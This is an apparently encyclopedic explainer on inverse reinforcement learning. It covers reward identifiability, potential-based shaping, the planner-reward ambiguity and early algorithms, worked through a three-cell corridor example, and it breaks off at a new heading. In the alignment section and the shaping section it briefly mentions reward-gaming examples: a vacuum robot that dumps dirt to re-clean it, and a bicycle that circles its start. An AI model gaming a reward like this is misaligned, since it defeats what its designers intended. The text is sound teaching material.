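# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring reward functions from expert demonstrations, and its failures on long-horizon tasks

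## What is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program starts with a reward function, which gives a numerical score to situations or actions, and learns by trial and error to make its total score as high as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with the agent's behaviour, assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal reasonably well, and works backwards to the reward function.

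The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998. According to *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Russell's version starts from a record of the agent's behaviour over time and a model of its environment, and asks for the reward. Two years later came three algorithms for it, from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The idea has older relatives. Control engineers know a similar problem as inverse optimal control, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) credits to Kalman. Economists, meanwhile, had been inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived independently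 at much the same mathematics. (Rust did some of that early economic work.)

### A corridor with three cells

In a small example, an agent moves between three cells in a row: Coffee (C), Hall (H) and Office (O). It starts in the Hall, where it can step left to Coffee or right to the Office. From either end, it can only move back to the Hall. An episode lasts three moves, so there are four possible walks: HCHC, HCHO, HOHC and HOHO.

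The agent could be given either of two tasks. In the simple task, it should be in the Office as often as possible, and the best walk is HOHO. In the ordered task, it should fetch a coffee and then deliver it to the Office, and HCHO is the only walk that does this.

Most work on IRL describes a situation like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has these parts:

- A set of states S, here the three cells.
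- A set of actions A, here left and right from the Hall and "return" from the ends.
- Transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the corridor these are all 0 or 1. If the floor were slippery, a step to the right might reach the Office only nine times in ten.
- A reward R(s), the score for being in state s. Some authors attach the reward to a state and an action together, or to a whole transition.
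- A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy. For example, HOHO is shorthand for the trajectory (Hall, right, Office, return, Hall, right, Office). A demonstration is a trajectory from the agent whose reward the observer wants to know. The literature usually calls that agent the expert.

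The value of a policy from a given state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to the policy:

V^π(s) = E( R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ), with s₀ = s

where E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy. For the simple task, let the Office pay 1 and the other cells 0, and let γ be 0.9. HOHO reaches the Office after one move and again after three, so it earns 0.9 + 0.9³ = 1.629. HOHC earns 0.9, HCHO earns 0.729 and HCHC nothing. HOHC and HCHO each visit the Office once; HOHC comes out ahead only because it gets there sooner.

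An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. Nobody needs to list all the trajectories to find it, which is just as well, since their number explodes in anything bigger than a corridor. The optimal value V obeys Bellman's equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In words, a state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of the best next state. In an episode of fixed length, V also depends on how many moves remain, so one solves the equation backwards from the end. With one move left, the Hall is worth 0.9, because the agent can step into the Office. With two moves left, the Office is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 and Coffee is worth 0.81. At the start, with three moves left, going right is worth 0.9 × 1.81 = 1.629 and going left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent goes right.

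### The problem, and what it assumes

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward function. It knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and usually the discount factor, along with either the expert's whole policy or, more realistically, a set of demonstrations. It has to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a paper from May 2026, still defines the problem this way. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a somewhat looser definition, in which the learner looks for the reward that "best explains" what the expert did.

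In the corridor, a learner who knows the map and sees HOHO several times must choose values for R(C), R(H) and R(O). A natural answer is 1 for the Office and 0 elsewhere, but many other values fit the same walk, including 0 everywhere.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is good at getting what it wants. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* refers to "observed, optimal behavior", while *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of Brown University lecture slides by Parr (2024), assumes only that the behaviour is "(near) optimal". Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If behaviour had no dependable connection with reward, an agent that walked to Coffee every time might want to reach the Office but be bad at navigating.

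Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and methods account for this in different ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists typically assume the decision maker sees things the observer does not, so an optimal choice looks random from outside. Other methods let the expert make mistakes and assume only that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The classical setting also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees every step of each demonstration. These assumptions are hard to meet outside a simulator, and much later work tries to do without one or the other.

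### Copying the actions instead

Behaviour cloning is a more direct way to learn from an expert. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. It doesn't require a model of the environment or assume that the expert is optimal. Cloning HOHO gives the policy of going right in the Hall.

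The weakness shows when a small error takes the learner somewhere the expert never went, where there are few or no examples. Lecture notes from Stanford University describe one remedy, in which the learner runs its current policy, the expert says what they would have done at each step, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. This works, but the expert has to stay available, and the learner has to retrain in every round.

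*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) counts IRL as a kind of imitation learning, whereas Rawat and Rust use "imitation learning" to mean copying the expert's behavior and contrast it with IRL. "Apprenticeship learning" generally means learning to perform a task from demonstrations, with or without inferring a reward first. Learning a reward from stated preferences is different because a person says which of two outcomes is better and need not demonstrate anything.

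### Why want the reward?

Suppose someone swaps the two rooms at the ends of the corridor, so that the Office is now on the left. The clone still turns right and arrives at the coffee machine. A learner that had correctly inferred that the reward is for reaching the Office would replan using the new map and turn left.

The main argument for IRL, which Russell made at the outset, is that a reward function still applies when the environment changes. As Arora and Doshi report it, even a slight change, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

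Some experimental evidence supports this. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An agent trained with an imitation method that matches the expert's pattern of states and actions failed completely, while an agent given a reward from an IRL method designed for transfer developed a new, crawling gait. The result is for one simulated body, and the accompanying proof covers only environments without randomness and rewards that depend on the state alone. Transfer also requires the learner to have found the right reward, or one close enough, and a good fit to the demonstrations does not guarantee that.

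A more mundane reason is that rewards are tedious to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. One could award +1 for each action that brings its speed closer to that of the car beside it and −1 for each that widens the gap. But the reward must also cover keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting in too close to the car behind, and each addition needs a weight relative to the others. Human drivers make these trade-offs but can't state the weights, so IRL tries to infer them from the driving. In an early success, researchers used IRL to learn a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could perform advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024)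 fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself. Ng and Russell had animals in mind as well as machines, and teaching slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of behaviour whose purpose one might want to recover. Economists infer preferences so that they can forecast behaviour under conditions nobody has yet experienced. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the rate by much, so a model that only summarised past sales could not predict the effect of a large cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), in a study that Rawat and Rust recount, inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. They concluded that a lower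 tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people actually want, became interested in IRL because hand-written rewards go wrong in ways their designers fail to foresee. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt gets the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. If behaviour is evidence of what people value, a machine might learn the reward from that behaviour, and nobody would have to write it by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats IRL as one way to model what a user wants, but with reservations. One is that demonstrations can be a poor way to communicate a preference. Someone who would like coffee at eight every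 morning can just say so, instead of making it themselves at eight for several days so that a machine can infer the preference.

### Task length and planning horizon

"Horizon" refers to two different quantities in this literature, which causes some confusion. One is task length, the number of steps a task takes, which is three in the corridor and perhaps thousands for a robot tidying a kitchen. A "long-horizon task" has many steps.

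An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it chooses an action. Most authors, including Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, express it through the discount factor γ, where a larger γ means a longer horizon. In one example from Yao and colleagues, intensive care doctors differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. They interpret the more aggressive practice as a sign of a smaller γ, because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's state. Two doctors could therefore share a reward and still behave differently. The learner's horizon is chosen separately, and *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it need not equal the expert's.

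The two quantities can vary independently. In a thousand-step task with a single reward at the end, the reward keeps about 37 per cent of its weight at the start if the discount factor γ is 0.999. If γ is 0.9, it keeps less than one part in 10⁴⁵, so the agent has practically no reason to start, although the task is the same length. Both ends of the corridor lead back to the Hall, and with any γ above zero, the best policy for the simple task is to turn right at every opportunity.

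## Why can many rewards explain the same behaviour?

Suppose an observer watches the agent in the corridor walk HOHO every time. All four possible walks pass through the Hall at the same moments, so the Hall's reward adds the same amount to each and can't affect the choice. HOHO is therefore optimal whenever R(O) is at least R(C). The natural answer, 1 for the Office and 0 elsewhere, satisfies this, but so do −5 for the Office and −6 for Coffee, with any number in the Hall. So does any constant reward, which makes all four walks equally good.

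Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Repeating the same demonstration doesn't solve it, because every reward that explains the first demonstration also explains the hundredth.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. To keep the notation short, we call the expert's action in each state a1. In the corridor, a1 is "right" in the Hall and "return" at either end. P_a1 is the transition table for a1, a square matrix with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and P_a is the corresponding table for another action a. R and V are now columns with one number per state, and the walk goes on forever instead of stopping after three moves.

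Under the expert's policy, each state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a1 leads, so V = R + γP_a1 V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The rest of the proof, which Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, compares actions. A state's own reward is the same whatever the agent does there, so it drops out. The policy is optimal if a1 always leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does, which means P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Substituting for V gives the condition in the form that The Gradient quotes:

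(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

The inverse in the middle equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so it gives the expected number of times the expert visits each state from each starting state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by R gives the value of the expert's policy. The factor on the left is the change in the probability of each next state when the agent takes a1 instead of a. The condition therefore requires that the expert can never gain by deviating for one move and then returning to its policy.

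In the corridor, only the Hall offers a choice, and its row of the condition is V(O) − V(C) ≥ 0. Both ends lead back to the Hall, so V(O) and V(C) differ only in their immediate rewards, and the condition reduces to R(O) − R(C) ≥ 0, as we found earlier.

With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) of these inequalities. Every constant reward satisfies them in every environment, and if two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. There is therefore always more than one solution. Because the inequalities are linear, Ng and Russell could find a solution by linear programming, but they had to add a criterion for choosing among the candidates.

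### Potential-based shaping

The ambiguity grows if the reward can depend on the whole transition from one state to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a family of changes to the reward that leave the optimal policies alone in every environment. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

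F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

We can check this in the corridor by giving Coffee a potential of 2 and the other cells 0, with γ = 0.9 as before. Stepping into Coffee earns a bonus of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and stepping out brings a penalty of 2. The penalty comes one move later, so it is discounted to 1.8 and cancels the bonus. HCHO still earns 0.729 and HOHO still earns 1.629.

In an episode of fixed length, the potential must be set to zero after the last move. Otherwise, an agent that finished in Coffee would keep the bonus with no later deduction, and HOHC's total would rise from 0.9 to 2.358, above HOHO's. With this rule, all four walks keep their original totals.

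*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives the general proof. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, the best action stays the best.

This result is useful to reward designers because it lets them give a learner hints without changing the task. Klassen quotes a 1998 case in which two researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal but forgot to penalise it for heading away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Basing the reward on a potential prevents this, because the bicycle loses whatever it gained by heading towards the goal when it heads back.

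IRL cannot distinguish a reward from its infinitely many shaped versions, however much optimal behaviour is available. Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. In any single environment, many other changes also preserve it.

### When the expert's choices are partly random

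An expert who always takes the best action reveals which action is best and nothing about the margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an expert who sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are. Formally, this expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy is a measure of randomness. Its policy is

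π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

where Q and V now include the entropy bonus. With enough data, an observer can estimate these probabilities as closely as needed, and they show how much better one action is than another. That sounds like enough to fix the reward, but it isn't. Cao and colleagues proved that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, one can pick any value function v whatsoever and find exactly one reward f that goes with both:

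f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The terms in v are a shaping term with its sign reversed, averaged over the next state. Suppose the expert in the corridor turns right 80 per cent of the time, and let λ = 1. Here are the rewards for two choices of v:

| Action | Reward if v = 0 everywhere | Reward if v(O) = 1.54 and v = 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right in the Hall | −0.22 | −1.61 |
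| Turn left in the Hall | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Return from the Office | 0 | 1.54 |
| Return from Coffee | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the middle column are for turning right. Those in the last column are for being in the Office, however the agent gets there. With either set, the agent turns right exactly 80 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the two rooms, an agent rewarded for turning right will still mostly turn right and end up at the coffee machine, while an agent rewarded for being in the Office will mostly turn left.

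Many rewards can explain the same behaviour because the policy doesn't contain enough information to determine them all. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions.

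Cao and colleagues also proved that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant by watching the agent act on it under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities. Swapping the rooms would not be a sufficient change. It would show whether the agent likes turning right or likes the Office, but not how much it likes the Hall, because the agent still stands there on every second move whatever it does. If the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward.

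Making the reward depend only on the state also helps. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant only if no non-constant potential turns one state-only reward into another. The corridor fails this test because a potential can give one value to the Hall and another to both ends. It would pass if the agent could also wait in the Hall, since an observer could then see how often the agent stayed rather than left.

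### When the ambiguity matters

Someone who only wants a good policy for the same corridor can use either column of the table. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general method. They worked out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data the same, and which would leave the result of each use of the reward the same. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

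By this test, most kinds of data are good enough to find an optimal policy in the environment they came from. One exception is error-free comparisons between trajectories, which give a ranking but not the size of the differences. An agent needs those sizes to choose between risky options. Comparisons with occasional mistakes can be more informative, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. This works only if the mistakes follow a statistical pattern that the learner knows.

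A change of environment is more dangerous. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step to the right reaches the Office nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in the Hall. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping averages 0.9 per attempt. So does a reward of 0 for arriving and 9 for slipping, so no behaviour on this floor can distinguish them. On a floor where half of all steps fail, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5. If the first reward is the true one, a learner that inferred the second now has a strong incentive to slip. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. The theorem covers rewards that depend on where the agent lands. Rewards that depend only on states and actions avoid this problem, but not the one in the table.

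Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, objected that this test gives only a yes or a no, although a use that fails it might fail by very little. They proposed measuring the largest loss that any reward consistent with the data could cause, then choosing the option that minimises that loss. For example, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and someone who has seen only HOHO wants to know how much more the agent values it than HCHC. The true difference could be anything from 0 to 1.629, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.81, which is wrong by at most 0.81. Without demonstrations, the difference could also be negative and the worst error would be 1.629, so here the demonstration halves the worst error.

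### Choosing what to watch

Since new settings can reveal so much about a reward, a learner could try to choose them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) considered a person who has the same private reward across a series of tasks, each of which adds its own known reward. For example, a driver values courtesy to pedestrians equally whether parallel parking or driving to work. In their setting, where rewards depend on the state, two private rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

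When the learner can design the tasks, it can find the private reward by binary search. In each state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth 0. The learner attaches a known bonus or penalty to staying and watches what the person does. Staying means the private reward and the bonus add up to at least 0. The learner adjusts the bonus and repeats, halving the range of possible rewards each time. If the reward is known to lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks narrow it to an interval about 0.002 wide, and the learner runs the search in all states at once.

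Few people would agree to demonstrate tasks invented for this purpose, so Amin and colleagues also study the case where the learner doesn't choose the tasks and they can arrive in any order. The learner may then never find the reward, because it might be given the same task every time. But it can limit its mistakes, meaning the tasks in which its own policy is worse than the optimal one by more than ε. For a reward with d unknown parameters, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε).

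Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner a fixed set of environments. The learner first cycles through them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each new demonstration in the environment expected to be most informative. They tested this on sets of 100 random mazes with the same three goals. A version that skipped the initial cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version without cycling often chose mazes with all the goals walled off. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders aimlessly, which shows that no ordinary cell is worth more than another.

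The full method, the one the proofs cover, caught up only after about 60 demonstrations, so the theory is more conservative than necessary. The mazes had just 49 cells, and the learner was given the simulated expert's exact level of randomness.

Villin and colleagues proved that the error across the available set of environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of the set's size. An environment outside the set may depend on some part of the reward that no environment in the set reveals, and more demonstrations from the set never remove the resulting error. This failure can occur in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where teaching in one yields a reward that works in both, but teaching in the other does not.

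### Goals or mistakes?

So far the observer has known how the expert turns a reward into actions, whether the expert does this perfectly or with a known amount of noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a "planner", a function that takes a reward and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both p and R from it.

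Here are some pairs that produce HOHO:

- a competent planner, with a reward for being in the Office
- a planner that always does the worst it can, with a penalty for being in the Office
- a planner that walks HOHO whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0
- a planner that looks only at the next move, with a reward of 1 for each move the agent in fact makes.

Any reward can explain the same behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Observing the agent in new environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If the rooms change places, the incompetent agent that hates the Office will turn left, just like the competent agent that loves it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the problem remains even when the observer knows the person's complete policy, which specifies what they would do in every situation.

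Scientists often deal with this sort of thing by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Given a planner and a reward, a few more lines of code produce the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce the planner that ignores its reward, or the reward for doing whatever the agent does. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
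3. A sensible account of a person has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the program has to be longer.

A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the empty explanations over the sensible one. It also would not distinguish a goal from its opposite, since (p, R) and the pair that minimises the negated reward differ by only a couple of minus signs.

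The third step is the weakest, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture it, while they prove the others for any reasonable programming language. Their evidence is that human error looks complicated. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Someone may still find a compact theory of human error. That would solve the problem of the empty explanations, but the negated reward would be as simple as before. One could also pick a programming language in which the right answer is short, but choosing that language would require knowing the answer.

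### What could break the tie

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Ordinary IRL already makes one, that the expert is close to optimal, which rules out the agent that hates the Office.

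Inferring rewards is difficult because people make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

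One approach is to model people's biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), inferred an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and its tendency to overvalue the near future, though a few actions often fitted several explanations. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that people's mistakes, when modelled correctly, carry extra information about what they want, but that wrongly assuming people are rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour altogether.

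Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data, using a neural network as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this is not enough by itself because the negated reward is also consistent with that assumption. They therefore also assumed either that the person plans close to optimally or that the reward is already known for some tasks. On simulated agents with various biases, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. A better network would reduce this loss, but the method would still need one of the added assumptions.

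Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal they are. Each limit rules out some rewards, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. None of the demonstrators has to be near-optimal if together they cover enough of the environment. However, someone has to judge how badly each demonstrator is doing in order to declare the limits.

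Asking people what they want helps with the ambiguities described earlier. But answering a question is also an action, and the complete policy already includes it, so the observer still has to assume that people know what they want and report it honestly.

Looking inside the agent is more promising. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think she will lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. This works only if the variables mean what their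 names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

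## How did the first algorithms choose one reward?

Many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, so an algorithm that returns only one needs an additional rule for choosing it. The algorithms of the 2000s differ mainly in that rule, although the Bayesian ones do not select a single reward.

### The linear program of 2000

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the expert's choices look clearly right. Among all the rewards that satisfy their optimality condition, they took the one with the largest gap between the value of the expert's action and the value of the next best action, added up over the states. Doubling every reward doubles the gap, so they also had to cap the size of the rewards. Finally, they subtracted a penalty for large rewards, which, as The Gradient explains, pushes the reward in most states to exactly zero.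 The program maximises

Σ over s of ( Q(s, a1) − max over a ≠ a1 of Q(s, a) ) − λ Σ over s of |R(s)|

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty.

The only gap in the corridor is in the Hall, where it equals 0.9 × (R(O) − R(C)). Suppose the expert walks HOHO and no reward may exceed 1 in size. If λ is below 0.9, the program returns 1 for the Office, −1 for Coffee and 0 for the Hall. If λ is above 0.9, the penalty outweighs the gap and the program returns 0 everywhere, which is the empty answer the rule was meant to exclude. Nothing in HOHO suggests that the expert dislikes coffee; the −1 appears only because it widens the gap. It is harmless in this corridor, but in a building where the shortest way to the Office ran past the coffee machine, an agent with this reward might take a pointless detour.

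Ng and Russell tried the program on a gridworld, a map of square cells, in which a single cell carried the reward. The inferred reward became simpler as they raised λ. They also tested a version for continuous states on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Because there are infinitely many states, this version checks the constraints at only a sample of them. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), it also represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and penalises violations of the optimality condition instead of forbidding them, in case no choice of weights makes the expert exactly optimal.

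Their third algorithm needs only demonstrations, not the expert's full policy. It starts with a random policy and looks for the reward under which the expert outperforms that policy by the widest margin. It then finds the best policy for this reward, adds it to the policies it compares with the expert, and repeats. The Brown University slides describe the algorithm as "not very practical/efficient but still important first step". Four years later, Ng and a student developed an algorithm with guarantees that uses a similar loop.

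### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) assumes that someone can list what a reward might depend on, even if nobody can say how much each item matters. For driving, the list might include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. Each item is a feature, a number between 0 and 1 that the learner can compute in any state. The reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of k features and w is a vector of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

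The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E( φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … )

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π). The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, without knowing the weights, by averaging over the demonstrations.

Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then, whatever the true weights are,

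|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and the fact that w has length at most 1. The learner therefore never has to settle which reward is the true one. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations does about as well as the expert under all of them.

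To find such a policy, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the MDP with these weights as the reward, compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

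The three features in the corridor record whether the walker is in Coffee, the Hall or the Office, in that order. The expert's walk, HOHO, has feature expectations (0, 1.81, 1.629). If the first learner walks HCHC, its feature expectations are (1.629, 1.81, 0). Subtracting the learner's from the expert's gives (−1.629, 0, 1.629), and scaling that to length 1 gives weights of −0.71 for Coffee, 0 for the Hall and 0.71 for the Office. The best walk for these weights is HOHO. Its feature expectations equal the expert's, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

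The weights again penalize coffee, though the expert may not dislike it. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that they guarantee the policy's performance but not that the learned reward matches the expert's.

Often no single policy on the list matches the expert, so the learner has to mix several, drawing one at random at the start and keeping to it. Suppose the expert does the ordered task by walking HCHO, with feature expectations (0.9, 1.81, 0.729). A learner that starts with HCHC finds HOHO next, and can then match the expert exactly by walking HOHO about 45 per cent of the time and HCHC about 55 per cent. The guarantee holds, since the mixture has the same value as HCHO under every reward that is a weighted sum of these features. But the learner never delivers a coffee, because the features record how often it visits each room but not the order.

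Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds, and that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides on the paper, Ge points out that the number of demonstrations depends on how many features there are, not on the size of the state space. The bound is very conservative, however. By this formula, coming within a tenth of the largest possible value with 95 per cent confidence takes about 100,000 demonstrations when there are 64 features.

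In experiments the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng built gridworlds of 128 by 128 cells, in which three moves in ten failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave about one region in ten a reward. With one feature per region, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed many times more. Two others, which learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region, never did as well, because the best action varies within a region. The test favoured the algorithm, since the expert was optimal and the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features.

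The driving experiment had no true reward at all. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a busy highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm had 15 features, for the lane and the distance to the nearest car, and ran for 30 rounds, after which the researchers picked a policy by inspection. These are the results for collisions:

| Style | Expert's share of time in collision | Learner's share | Weight on collisions |
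|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of time in collision, but the first was trying to hit other cars while the second was indifferent to collisions. The learned weight on collisions was clearly positive for the first and nearly zero for the second. This is encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will reflect such differences, and five demonstrations by one driver are not much evidence. The learner also matched some behaviour less closely, spending 32 per cent of the time in the middle lane when the driver who hit as many cars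 as possible spent 47 per cent there.

### Margins and bad experts

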